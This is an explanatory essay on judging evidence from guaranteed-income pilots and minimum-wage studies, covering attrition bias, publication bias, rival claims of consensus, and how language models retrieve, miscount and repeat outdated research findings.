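Eva Vivalt, one of the economists on the OpenResearch trial, compared the results of many evaluations of development programs in *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020). The effects of the same kind of program varied a great deal from study to study, but some of this variation was predictable. Government-run programs tended to have smaller effects than those run by academics or nonprofits, even after Vivalt accounted for sample size. A model asked about a planned government program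 should therefore give extra weight to studies of government programs and be wary of promising that the program will match the results of a carefully run pilot.

The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that supports guaranteed income and has funded pilots, argues in *Right on Time* (2026) that cash has its largest and most consistent effects at moments of transition, such as a birth, a layoff or release from prison. It cites young people leaving foster care in New York City, whose rate of homelessness fell from 13% to 1% within a year. On this view, broad long-run averages hide the cases where cash does the most good.

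That could well be true, and if so, a trial of low-income adults in general is weak evidence about people leaving prison. But the report's examples come from different pilots and involve different outcomes, with parole violations in one place and applications for training in another. The group counts more than 250 pilots, and among that many, some striking results would turn up by chance. The argument would be much stronger if researchers named the transitions and outcomes in advance and then found the same pattern in new trials.

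### The largest pilot lost more than half its sample

Los Angeles ran the largest of the thirty pilots. It paid 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year and had a control group of 4,992. Nearly all the participants were parents living in poverty. In the illustration above, this pilot carries 32% of the total weight when τ is zero. Without it, the pooled effect would be +0.6 points instead of −0.8.

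One large study doesn't deserve that much weight. Kim, Castro and colleagues (2024) report in *The American Guaranteed Income Studies* that 2,244 recipients and 1,452 controls answered the survey at 12 months. That is 70% of the recipients but only 29% of the controls, and 55% of the whole sample did not respond.

Unequal attrition can make a policy appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that the payments did nothing to employment, and that people who skipped the survey were 10 points less likely to work than people who answered it. The survey would then overstate employment by 7.1 points among controls, 71% of whom are missing, but by only 3.0 points among recipients. Comparing the people who answered would make the payments appear to reduce employment by about 4 points. If the people who skipped the survey were 10 points more likely to work, the same comparison would show a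 rise of about 4 points. Enrolling ten times as many people would produce the same false result with a smaller standard error.

In Los Angeles, employment rose from 33% to 48% among recipients and from 36% to 55% among controls, so the estimated effect is a fall of 4 points relative to controls. Kim and colleagues filled in missing survey answers using multiple imputation, in which software predicts each missing answer from other information about the participant and repeats this several times to reflect the uncertainty. For seven in ten controls, the 12-month outcome is predicted this way. The method works if people who skipped the survey resemble otherwise similar people who answered it, but the survey can't show whether they do.

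One rough way to discount such a study is to add the square of a plausible bias to SE² + τ². With τ at zero and no allowance for bias, the Los Angeles pilot gets as much weight as about 24 median-sized pilots. Allowing for a 4-point bias in its result reduces that to fewer than two, assuming the small pilots are unbiased. They are probably biased too, since attrition averaged 37% in the pilots where it could be calculated.

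The report's summary gives a much more favorable impression of the pilot's effect on work, saying that recipients were significantly more likely than controls to secure full-time employment "than to remain unemployed not looking for work." After a year, 15% of recipients had full-time jobs and 3% were out of work and not looking, a ratio of 5 to 1. Among controls the figures were 18% and 4%, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. The claim compares these ratios, each of which depends on a very small group, even though a smaller share of recipients than of controls had full-time jobs. Recipients were also nearly twice as likely to be looking for work, at 19% against 10%.

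Officials and advocates have repeated the favorable version. In a press release from the Los Angeles Community Investment for Families Department, a city council member said the pilot "proved beyond a doubt" that families with a guaranteed income are more likely to stay employed. Economic Security Project's *ESCA Guaranteed Income Policy Briefs* says that recipients in California's largest pilots, including this one, found full-time work at up to twice the rate of control groups. In Los Angeles, the share with full-time jobs rose by 8 percentage points among recipients and 9 among controls. A language model that retrieves the press release and the brief, but not the table near the end of the report, would probably tell a user that the pilot increased employment.

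A reviewer can also screen studies for soundness before weighting them. University of Chicago Urban Labs chose randomized trials with a published analysis plan, enough participants to detect an effect, and little difference in attrition between the groups. Peer review would be a less useful filter here because, according to *Effects of Recent Guaranteed Income Pilots in the United States* (2025), a large proportion of the evaluations appeared outside the academic literature, without rigorous review. The OpenResearch trial is still a working paper, and it's more trustworthy than the Los Angeles pilot mainly because it lost few participants and its researchers could check participants' answers against employers' records.

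### What all the pilots have in common

All thirty pilots took place at least partly during the COVID-19 pandemic or soon after it. The national unemployment rate reached 14.8% in April 2020. The federal government then sent most adults three payments of up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400, expanded unemployment benefits, and paid parents a monthly child tax credit for six months. Unemployment had fallen substantially by the time most of the pilots began, and inflation then reached its highest level since the 1970s.

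Recipients and controls in each pilot lived through the same events, so the timing doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it could change the size of the effect. An extra $500 a month might matter less to a family that is also receiving federal payments, and leaving a job might feel safer when employers are struggling to hire. Corinth and Mayhew found no clear relationship between a pilot's timing and its result, but none of the pilots offers a comparison with an ordinary economy.

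Pooling doesn't solve this problem, because τ measures how much the settings differ from one another and can't capture a shift that affected all of them. A thirty-first pilot from 2022 would share the same shift. Pooling also can't correct for the pilots' short duration, which averaged 19 months.

Corinth and Mayhew advise caution for these reasons, even though they work at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank whose scholars have often criticized unconditional cash benefits. The institute says it takes no institutional positions. Their 500-recipient cutoff falls in a natural gap in the data, between 402 recipients and 695, and they report the positive average for all thirty pilots first. Both facts make it less likely that they chose the cutoff because it gave a negative number. They also list every pilot's size and effect, so anyone can try a different cutoff.

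Outside critics have been less careful. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, wrote that existing research, especially the larger randomized trials, was mostly in line with OpenResearch's results. That fits Compton, California, where employment fell by an estimated 5 points. But the pilot in Chelsea, Massachusetts, which had 1,067 recipients, did not measurably reduce work, as the article acknowledges.

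Supporters responded to the 2024 results partly by pointing to other benefits. Economic Security Project's *Addressing Misconceptions in 2024 Guaranteed Income Research* mentions better school grades among children in the Cambridge pilot and less severe partner violence in Los Angeles, but neither is evidence about whether recipients worked less.

### Results that never appear

A meta-analysis can weight only the results its authors can find. Publication bias arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish some results than others, and it can mislead even a reader who weights every published study correctly.

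Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, imagine a journal that publishes every statistically significant result but only one in ten of the others. If a policy's true effect were −2 points and every study of it had a standard error of 2 (both numbers are invented), only about 17% of the studies would find a significant effect, but they would make up two-thirds of the published ones. The average published effect would be −3.8 points, nearly twice the true one, and adding more studies from the same journal would make a reader more confident in that wrong estimate.

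Researchers usually detect publication bias by comparing precise studies with imprecise ones. Without publication bias, the imprecise estimates should be more scattered but have the same center. If imprecise studies that found little are missing, the remaining imprecise studies will have a larger average effect than the precise ones. Andrews and Kasy use departures from the expected pattern to estimate how likely each kind of result is to be published relative to the others. Their model allows the true effect to differ from study to study, as τ does in the weighting formula.

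They can then correct individual results. For any true effect, they calculate the range of estimates that a reader of published studies would see. They choose the true effect for which half of published estimates would be higher than the reported one and half lower. If journals favor significant results, the correction matters most for estimates about two standard errors from zero and makes little difference to those near zero or more than four standard errors away.

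The economists checked the method on 18 laboratory experiments that another team had repeated. Comparing the original and repeat results suggested that significant findings were more than thirty times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. The method that uses only the original studies gave a similar answer. After correction, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, up from 2.

An analysis of about a thousand estimates from 37 American minimum-wage studies found that insignificant results were about 30% as likely to be published as significant findings of job losses. The uncorrected estimate was that a 10% rise in the minimum wage lowered employment by about 0.4%. Correcting for publication bias reduced the estimate by more than half, to about 0.2%, which was still statistically significant.

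According to *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), an earlier correction by Doucouliagos and Stanley in 2009 found little or no evidence of job losses after removing the bias. The two corrections used different methods and sets of studies, but both found that the published literature exaggerated job losses. They differ on whether the remaining effect is small or close to zero. A language model that faithfully summarizes the uncorrected literature will also exaggerate the losses.

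The same correction is harder to justify for the cash pilots, where the small studies average +1.4 points and the large ones −3.2. It assumes that large and small studies have the same average true effect, but these pilots differed in their payments, participants and methods. Selective publication may still explain some of the gap, if cities and advocates published small pilots with encouraging results and didn't publish the others. Seventy of the 122 pilots have no published outcomes, although some of those are still running. The gap might also be chance. Under the assumptions of the illustration, it is about three standard errors if τ is zero but only 1.3 if τ is 6 points.

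Publication bias is less of a worry for the OpenResearch trial. Its estimate is 2.4 standard errors from zero, so it would need a noticeable correction if the researchers had published only because the result was significant. That seems very unlikely, because a trial that paid recipients $36 million and attracted wide attention before it ended would be hard to leave unpublished. This is a good reason to trust the trial, but the weighting formula doesn't include it.

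### When medicine ran the large trial afterwards

Doctors have often pooled small trials of a treatment and later seen the results of a large one. In *Discrepancies Between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials*, LeLorier, Grégoire and colleagues (1997) compared 12 trials of at least 1,000 participants each with 19 earlier meta-analyses on similar topics. Across 40 outcomes, agreement was only somewhat better than chance, according to *NEJM -- The Promise and Problems of Meta-Analysis* (2006), a republished editorial on the study. *Comparison of Large Versus Smaller Randomized Trials for Mental Health-Related Interventions* reports that the meta-analyses failed to predict the large trial's finding in a third of cases.

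Other comparisons gave less reason to discard a meta-analysis as soon as a large trial contradicts it. *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials* found that the two usually gave compatible results, and that disagreements were twice as common when the calculation ignored variation among the studies (setting τ to zero). Of the 15 disagreements that remained when this variation was included, ten had a plausible explanation: in five, the large and small trials had enrolled patients with different underlying risks; in four, the trials differed in their protocols or other specific ways; and in only one was the explanation possible publication bias.

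LeLorier also treated the large trial's result as correct, but large trials disagree with one another too. Researchers later examined 289 pairs of large medical trials that tested the same treatment in the same kind of patients and measured the same outcome. The results were compatible in 73% of those pairs, and in the same percentage of 133 comparisons between large trials drawn from LeLorier's article. Large trials therefore agreed with one another about as well as meta-analyses had agreed with large trials.

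A large trial that contradicts the earlier evidence is therefore a strong reason to run another trial somewhere else. In the cash example, with τ at 3 points, one trial with 1,000 recipients and 2,000 controls has an expected squared error of 12.8 as an estimate of the average effect. Doubling its size would reduce that to 10.9, while adding a second trial of the original size in a different place would reduce it to 6.4.

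## What counts as a consensus: the minimum wage

No large randomized trial has ever tested a minimum-wage law. Economists instead compare places that raised their minimum with places that didn't, and dozens of such studies disagree about whether the higher wage cost jobs. A language model that has to summarize them in a sentence may well report "the consensus," but people use that word for at least three things:

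- agreement among experts, which a poll measures
- agreement among estimates, which shows up when someone lines up the results of many studies
- the verdict of a review, in which a few researchers read the studies and judge what they add up to

Summaries of the minimum wage evidence disagree. The Economic Policy Institute's *Myths vs. facts about the minimum wage* says that in 90% of "high-quality economic studies," a higher minimum raises pay "without meaningfully increasing unemployment." The institute is a think tank that campaigns for higher minimum wages. The economist David Neumark (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a talk that Stanford's Hoover Institution published in April. According to the institution's summary, "most credible evidence" shows that higher minimums reduce employment among low-skill workers.

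### Polling the economists

Economists once had a consensus that raising the minimum wage reduces employment among young and less-skilled workers, but they no longer do. According to Freakonomics, 90% of American Economic Association members in a 1976 survey agreed with this claim.

The best-known recent polls come from a University of Chicago panel of prominent economists. In 2015, when the federal minimum wage was $7.25 an hour, the panel considered whether raising it to $15 by 2020 would make employment of low-wage workers "substantially lower," in the wording published by the university's Kent Clark Center. The Washington Examiner reported in *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs* that 26% agreed, 24% disagreed, and 38% were uncertain. The rest did not answer.

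The panel voted on $15 again in 2021. Conservative Daily News (2021) reports that 45% now expected job losses and 14% did not. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports 50% to 16%, which would fit the same votes if Cato left out panelists who didn't answer.

The Kent Clark Center's 2021 statement was that a $15 minimum "would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states." It left out the word "substantially," which had been in the 2015 statement. Richard Schmalensee of MIT commented in 2015, "Lower, probably; substantially lower, not clear at all." Someone with that opinion could vote "uncertain" in 2015 and "agree" in 2021 without having changed their mind. A model that retrieved only the percentages would miss the difference in wording and might conclude that economists had turned against the minimum wage between the two polls.

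Neither vote was about the effects of past increases. Going from $7.25 to $15 more than doubles the minimum, and several panelists said in 2015 that the existing studies were a poor guide to a change that large.

Other polls ask whether economists favor an increase, which is partly a question about values. An earlier Cato Institute paper cites a 2005 survey in which 17% wanted to raise the federal minimum from $5.15 to $6.15, and a 2013 Chicago poll in which nearly half called a $9 minimum "desirable policy." In a more recent survey by the Employment Policies Institute, nearly three-quarters of the economists opposed a $15 minimum, according to Fox News' *Economists warn $30 minimum wage could kill jobs, spike prices*. (That group opposes high minimum wages and shares its initials with the Economic Policy Institute, so a model could easily attribute one group's numbers to the other.)

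Someone can expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment and still support it. Neumark, who is convinced that it does reduce employment, also says that a regulation can put somebody out of work without being a bad idea. Supporters usually hope to reduce poverty, and Lehner, Massenbauer and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Effects of Minimum Wage Increases on Poverty and Food Hardship* that a $1 rise lowers the poverty rate of working-age adults by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. A model shouldn't use that estimate to answer a question about jobs, because it measures a different outcome.

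### How the old agreement broke down

The agreement of the 1970s rested on a simple theory. If employers compete for workers and each has to pay the going wage, a law that raises the wage makes some workers cost more than they bring in, so employers hire fewer of them. The data seemed to fit this theory. In 1982, economists who reviewed studies of national trends estimated that each 10% rise in the minimum wage reduced teenage employment by 1% to 3%.

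New Jersey raised its minimum wage by 19% in April 1992, and David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants there and across the border in Pennsylvania, where the minimum had not changed. Their 1994 paper found no sign that New Jersey had lost jobs, and employment there may have risen. The Nobel laureate James Buchanan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that no self-respecting economist would claim that raising the minimum wage increases employment.

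Neumark and William Wascher replied with a more useful objection. They collected payroll records from restaurants in the two states and found that employment in New Jersey had fallen by about 4% relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger returned to the question in 2000 using government payroll records and again found little or no effect. The dispute about New Jersey was largely over which employment data to trust.

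In *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century*, Dube and Lindner (2024) also describe how easily early statistical results changed sign. In a 1992 study of state minimums, Neumark and Wascher estimated a positive effect on teenage employment, but the estimate turned negative when they adjusted for the share of teenagers in school. The adjustment may be a mistake, because a higher minimum wage could change how many teenagers stay in school.

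Many of the economists who accepted Card and Krueger's result explained it by monopsony, which means that employers have some power to set wages. An employer can have this power without being the only one in town, for example because workers don't know about other jobs or can't easily get to them.

Suppose a nursing home employs ten aides at $15 an hour and would have to offer $16 to attract another. It would then have to pay the other ten $16 as well, so the eleventh aide would add $26 an hour to payroll. If an extra aide brings in $22 an hour, the home leaves the job unfilled. Now suppose a law sets the minimum wage at $16. The home has to pay its ten aides $16 whether or not it hires another, so the eleventh adds only $16 and is worth hiring. At a minimum of $23, each of these aides would cost more than they bring in, and the home would cut jobs.

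The monopsony model therefore predicts that a moderate minimum wage can raise employment and a very high one will reduce it. One study that Dube and Lindner cite supports the prediction about moderate minimums. In American retail between 2010 and 2016, employment rose after minimum-wage increases in places where a few employers did most of the hiring. It seems to have fallen elsewhere, although the fall was not statistically significant. The pattern was much weaker for restaurants.

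### Near neighbors or distant states

Much of the remaining disagreement is about which places to compare. Card and Krueger compared neighbors because a recession or a hot summer affects both sides of a state line. Neumark objects that neighbors may be a bad comparison because they are so similar. Arkansas has a higher minimum than Mississippi, and since the two states have similar politics, Arkansas may have raised its minimum because its economy was doing better. Its strong economy would hide any job losses from the increase. California's minimum is higher than Mississippi's for historical and political reasons, so Neumark considers those two states a cleaner comparison.

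That argument is plausible, but it also counts against comparing distant states such as California and Mississippi, which differ in housing costs, industries and migration. Estimates from such comparisons change a good deal when economists allow each state its own long-run trend.

In 2019 Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer published the most influential attempt to get past this. They studied 138 state minimum-wage increases between 1979 and 2016, comparing each with states that had not changed their minimum around that time, and counted the jobs at each wage level. After an increase, jobs paying less than the new minimum, about 1.7% of all employment, disappeared, as the law requires. The number of jobs paying up to $5 above the new minimum rose by about the same amount. This suggests that employers raised workers' pay and kept them on.

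### Two summaries of one literature

Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, reviewed the American studies that followed the work of the early 1990s. They asked each study's authors which estimate they considered best, which helps guard against picking numbers to suit a conclusion. Neumark says that more than 80% of the estimates were negative. The largest positive estimate came from economists who told the reviewers they no longer believed their own paper, but the reviewers kept it because leaving it out seemed dishonest. The blog Free Market Alternative (2021) quotes an article on the survey that gives the average elasticity as about −0.15, which means a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduces low-skilled employment by about 1.5%.

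Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, measured a different quantity, the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in a group's employment for each 1% rise in its pay. The median across 72 published studies was −0.13. If a new minimum wage raises the average pay of 100,000 low-wage workers by 10%, that median implies 1,300 fewer jobs, but the group's total earnings still rise by nearly 9%.

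The −0.13 is the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in pay, while the −0.15 is the change for each 1% rise in the legal minimum. Many teenagers already earn more than the minimum, so raising it by 10% might raise teenagers' average pay by only 3%. If their employment fell by 1.5%, the own-wage elasticity would be −0.5, almost four times Dube and Zipperer's median. Dube and Lindner criticize earlier reviews for mixing the two measures, and a language model that puts both numbers in one sentence repeats the mistake.

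The Economic Policy Institute's 90% appears to come from this database. In *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*, Zipperer, who has worked at the institute, reports that 90% of the 21 studies of broad groups of low-wage workers, or 19 of them, found no job loss or only a small one. "Small" means an elasticity between zero and −0.4. In the example of the 100,000 workers, a loss of almost 4,000 jobs would still count as small.

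| | Zipperer's 90% | Neumark's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 21 published studies | American studies since the early 1990s |
| Workers | Broad groups of low-wage workers | Often teenagers or high school dropouts |
| Outcome | Jobs per 1% rise in pay | Jobs per 1% rise in the minimum |
| An estimate counts toward the total if it is | Above −0.4 | Below zero |

A study with an own-wage elasticity of −0.2 would count toward both percentages.

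The choice of workers also matters. The median elasticity was −0.17 among the 51 studies of narrower groups, such as teenagers and restaurant workers, compared with +0.02 for the broad groups. Dube and Lindner argue that broad groups show the effect on everyone the law covers, whereas a study of teenagers counts a job that passes from a teenager to an adult as a job lost. That's a good reason to prefer the broad studies for the question most people are asking, though the narrow studies are the relevant ones for a question about teenagers. But Neumark says that studies of low-wage workers in particular show losses even more overwhelmingly, so both sides claim that the best-targeted studies support them.

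In its FAQ, the institute then goes further than its evidence. It answers "No" to the question of whether raising the minimum wage increases unemployment, on the grounds that research finds no significant impact on employment. A study can miss statistical significance because it is small, as with the cash trials. The institute also describes the studies as "high-quality," but the breadth of the research doesn't establish its quality. Finally, the institute uses evidence about employment to answer a question about unemployment, although the official statistics don't count a teenager who loses a job and stops looking for another as unemployed.

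Reviewers also use judgment, not only counts of studies, to reach a verdict. In an article published by Common Dreams (2021), an economist who had reviewed 55 studies for the British Treasury in 2019 described the effect of minimum wage increases on employment as "fairly small." In early 2021 the US Congressional Budget Office, which has to give Congress a number, projected that a $15 federal minimum would eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The Treasury review covered increases that had already happened, while the budget office was projecting the effect of a much larger one.

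### Why counting studies misleads

Counting the studies for and against, often called vote counting, can make a literature with no real disagreement look like a consensus for either side.

Suppose that the true own-wage elasticity is −0.2 everywhere, and that each study measures it with a standard error of 0.2. Both numbers are invented, but neither is unusual for this field. Chance alone would then scatter the estimates so that:

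- 84% of the studies find that employment fell
- 83% find no statistically significant effect
- 84% find either a loss that Zipperer would call small or no loss

An advocate on either side could truthfully quote one of these percentages. If 25 such studies were independent, pooling them would give a 95% confidence interval of −0.28 to −0.12, which would indicate a small but definite loss of jobs.

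Minimum-wage studies are far from independent. Many use the same state increases and the same government surveys, and the same people wrote many of them. Dube, Lindner and Zipperer all worked on the 2019 study. Dube and Zipperer also built the database, and Dube and Lindner wrote the 2024 survey. Neumark is an author of the 2021 review and some of the studies it covers. A model that retrieves the database, the 2024 survey and the institute's FAQ has three sources that give one group's reading of the evidence.

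The count also weights old and new studies equally. The median elasticity was −0.40 in studies published before 2010 and −0.04 in those published since. Better methods or less publication bias, discussed in the previous section, could explain the difference. *Minimum wage own-wage elasticity repository* (Dube and Zipperer, 2025) included 97 studies by September 2025, so any percentage a model learned from the 2024 version may be slightly out of date.

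### The argument in 2026

*Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2026) reanalyzed the 2019 study using nearly the same data. The 2019 study had divided the number of jobs in each state by the state's population at the time. If a state's population falls after a minimum wage increase, jobs can fall too without any change in jobs per resident.

When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez used a fixed population figure instead, total employment fell by 0.6% (standard error 0.3) with large states given more weight and by 1.3% (standard error 0.4) with all states weighted equally. Restaurant employment fell by 0.9% to 2.0% in all of their main estimates.

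Whether using the fixed figure corrects an error or introduces one depends on why the population changed. If the minimum wage drove people away, dividing by current population understates the damage. But if states that raised their minimums were already growing more slowly for another reason, such as expensive housing, using the fixed figure wrongly attributes that slower growth to the minimum wage. Most studies that test directly for migration find that a higher minimum doesn't cause it, according to Dube and Lindner.

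Nearly two-thirds of the 1.3% comes from jobs that paid at least $5 an hour more than the new minimum, which is another reason to doubt it. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez argue that when firms close, their better-paid jobs disappear too. That surely happens, but a general slowdown in those states would produce the same pattern. The restaurant losses are more convincing because they appear even with the original team's population figures.

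Dube's newer article on restaurants, *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, compares 30 states that raised their minimums with 20 that stayed at the federal $7.25. In the simplest comparison, restaurant pay in the states that raised their minimums rose by 7.7% relative to the others. A companion article looks at Arizona, Florida, Missouri and Nebraska, where voters approved large increases. By 2025 the average minimum across the four had gone from about $7.80 to $14, according to the excerpt in a research list from Business for a Fair Minimum Wage (2026), a campaign group.

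In those four states, Dube finds "no detectable employment effect" in restaurants. The estimated change in restaurant jobs per resident is a 0.3% fall, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3.4% fall to a 2.9% rise. Reporting this as proof of no effect would be wrong, because the interval includes a loss of one restaurant job in 30, as well as all the restaurant losses that Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez estimate. But these four states raised their minimums by far more than a typical state in the older data, so if the older losses were real, we would expect a larger loss here. The result counts in Dube's favor, though it doesn't settle the matter.

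California has produced a similar disagreement. In April 2024 the state raised the minimum wage for workers at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer estimated in 2025 that fast-food employment had fallen by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country, a loss of about 18,000 jobs. Denis Sosinskiy and Michael Reich, at the University of California, Berkeley, found no loss. The Economic Policy Institute says prices rose by 2.1%, or about eight cents on a $4 item.

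The two job estimates conflict, but perhaps less than "18,000 jobs lost" and "no jobs lost" suggest. If the new minimum raised average fast-food pay by at least 7%, a 2.7% fall in employment is an own-wage elasticity of −0.39 or closer to zero. The study that found 18,000 lost jobs would then be among those that Zipperer counts as finding little or no job loss.

There is still little evidence on very large increases. Clemens and Strain found that employment fell much more, relative to the size of the increase, after large increases than after small ones. In their main group of young workers without a high school diploma, the own-wage elasticity was −1.01 in the places with the largest increases and +0.46 in the other states that raised their minimums. Dube and Lindner found no such pattern in their 60 events, and they note that when Hungary doubled its minimum wage, the elasticity was only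 −0.22.

A model could fairly tell a user that most studies of past American minimum wage increases found small job losses or none, that economists still disagree about which is right, and that nobody knows much about the effects of increases as large as a doubling. This summary is less impressive than "90% of studies," but a reader who checked the sources would find it accurate.

### Can a language model find the consensus by itself?

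Perhaps a model could avoid the rival summaries by reading the studies directly. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus*, tried this with research on high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at temperatures that the standard theory can't explain. Physicists have argued about the reason since the 1980s.

The researchers took the most-cited tenth of the papers on superconductivity from each year between 1950 and 2025, almost 18,000 in all. An OpenAI model read the abstracts and scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each of nine explanations. It found some support for at least one explanation in 5,446 papers.

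The older literature mostly favored the standard theory of superconductivity, in which vibrations in the material pair up the electrons. After physicists discovered copper-based superconductors in the late 1980s, support spread across several rival explanations.

The consensus also changed when the researchers altered the weights. They multiplied each paper's scores by its citation count and by a factor that favored recent methods, so that a 40-year-old technique counted for about 14% as much as a new one. This increased support for an explanation involving waves of electric charge in the copper-based materials, and reduced support for the standard theory in simple elements such as lead.

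Cheng and colleagues suggest that the reweighting can reveal new interpretations before a plain count does. That seems doubtful for the simple elements, because the standard theory works well there and most physicists consider the matter closed. Few people write new papers about a settled question, so weights that favor recent methods can make the settled answer look weaker.

The same weights would also favor one side of the minimum wage debate. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez counted 3,390 works that cite the 2019 study, which would give it enormous influence. Their own paper criticizes the study, but its citation would add to that influence because the superconductivity method doesn't distinguish critical citations from supportive ones. Favoring recent methods would again favor the 2019 study over older work that found job losses.

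Rewording the instructions changed the physics scores very little in a test on 50 papers. Using a different OpenAI model changed them the most. These results show that the method is fairly stable, but there was no answer key to check whether it was right.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compares five AI tools with a manual review that some of the same researchers had already published. The review covered 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume," a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. The best tool found 42 of these articles and the worst found 7, mostly because the tools lacked access. When two of the tools ran in a browser with a university library login, one went from 42 articles to 82 and the other from 15 to 79.

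A chatbot researching minimum wages has the same problem, and probably a worse one, because advocacy groups put their summaries online for free while many journal articles are behind paywalls. The institute's FAQ and Neumark's talk may well turn up before most of the studies they summarize.

The researchers then gave three tools all 102 articles. The tools correctly identified the 18 that discussed the plume in any depth, but they also classed between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial discussions. In economics, that error could easily create a false consensus. Many papers on other subjects include a remark in their introductions that minimum wages have small or large effects on employment, and cite the same few studies. A tool that treats these remarks as findings counts those studies repeatedly.

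The tools' written summaries were mostly accurate, though one repeated a mistake in several of the articles, calling the plume moist when the original definition has dry air above a moist layer. All three tools described where the literature agreed with more confidence than the articles justified. One reported an "absolute consensus," although the researchers had told every tool not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it.

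## Stale answers: how outdated findings persist in models

A research summary can be accurate when written and wrong a year later. A stale answer presents as current a finding that once fairly described the evidence but no longer does. A claim that never had good support is an ordinary error.

An old finding can still be current. Nothing has overturned what Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues reported in 2017 about cash programs in developing countries, for example. A model can also report an outdated number accurately by dating it. "The first version of the paper reported a fall of 2.0 points" will always be true, but "the payments reduced participation by 2.0 points" is no longer the researchers' estimate.

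Two other problems can lead to the same wrong answer. The change may have come after the model's training cutoff, or the model may search but fail to find the newer document. Giving the model that document should fix both problems. The remedy is less clear when the training text already included the change, or when the model repeats the old finding even with the new document in its prompt.

### One paper, four abstracts

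The OpenResearch trial of $1,000 monthly payments shows how an answer can be stale about the very study it cites. Vivalt and colleagues released their working paper in July 2024 and have since changed the main numbers in its abstract at least three times:

| Version | Fall in recipients' own yearly income | Fall in labor market participation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | about $1,500 | 2.0 points |
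| By May 2025 | about $2,000 | 3.9 points |
| September 2025 | about $1,800 | 3.9 points |
| January 2026 | about $1,800 | 4.1 points |

All four versions of the paper by Vivalt and colleagues are easy to find online. OpenResearch's web page *NBER Working Paper* shows the July 2024 abstract with no indication of which version it comes from. OpenResearch's plain-language summary also gives the fall in earned income as roughly $1,500. The blog Marginal Revolution quoted the first abstract in July 2024. EconPapers, an online catalogue of economics research, has the $2,000 abstract on a page last updated in May 2025. Another catalogue, IDEAS, has the September 2025 abstract, but its suggested citation dates the paper to 2024.

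The paper has kept the same title and working paper number across versions, so a citation to "Vivalt et al., 2024" doesn't identify which version is meant. A chatbot can link to the right paper but quote a number that is no longer in it. A user who checked OpenResearch's website would find the same outdated number there.

The revisions probably reflect a change in measurement, since the latest survey-only estimate of 2.3 points is close to the original 2.0. The original figure is still inside the new 95% confidence interval. A user who is told "2.0 points" gets the right direction but about half the current best estimate.

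Other estimates changed too. In 2024 the payments appeared to lengthen the average spell without work by 1.1 months, but Vivalt and colleagues now estimate 0.8 months. The estimated loss of household income for each dollar received went from at least 21 cents to about 29 cents in the September 2025 version, and then to 28 cents. All four abstracts end by describing "a moderate labor supply effect," so if a model had given only that description, its answer would have stayed current.

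A model's knowledge of the correction could also be out of date. If its training text included the first two abstracts and little about the later ones, it might tell users that the economists had raised their estimate from $1,500 to $2,000. They did, but the $2,000 estimate is now outdated as well.

### Why models repeat the older claim

Models recall best what their training text repeats most, as the first section explained. When a study's findings change, most pages that reported the old findings stay as they are, often with no note that they are outdated. The old claim can therefore remain more common than the new one for years.

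Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, looked for this imbalance in Dolma, the public text collection used to train the language model OLMo 2. They searched it for the titles of reviews by Cochrane, an international organization that assesses all the available studies on a medical question. The older the review, the more often its title tended to appear.

Corrections are also worded differently from the claims they correct. Many articles about the older research answer the question "Does free money make people lazy?" in nearly those words. The newest abstract by Vivalt and colleagues instead mentions "a 4.1 percentage point decrease in labor market participation." A model could learn both and still connect a chatbot user's question about laziness to the older articles.

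News coverage of a correction may take a long time to appear. Riddell and Riddell released their reanalysis of the 1970s income experiments in 2025. In October 2026, Dolan (2026), in *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments*, still presented such a reanalysis as news. A model with a June 2026 training cutoff would have missed the article. The article also describes a study that "overturns decades of conventional wisdom", which is a stronger claim than one unreplicated reanalysis can support.

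Search can reintroduce the same imbalance. A query about the OpenResearch trial may return a 2024 newspaper article or the organization's summary ahead of the revised paper, and the model may then accurately repeat what the outdated page says.

### Eight models and 512 changed verdicts

Vladika and colleagues built the main test of whether models remember outdated findings. They collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024 and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turn each abstract into a question and a verdict on whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, or was not enough to tell.

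This produced 16,501 questions with verdicts. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the underlying research questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, while a 2019 review concluded that they may, though the benefit may be small. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all 512 cases by hand.

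Eight models answered the 512 questions without any documents. The researchers scored each model's answers once against the outdated verdicts and once against the latest ones. The score, called macro F1, runs from 0 to 100 and weights the three verdicts equally.

| Model | Score against outdated verdicts | Score against latest verdicts | Answers matching the outdated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
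| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
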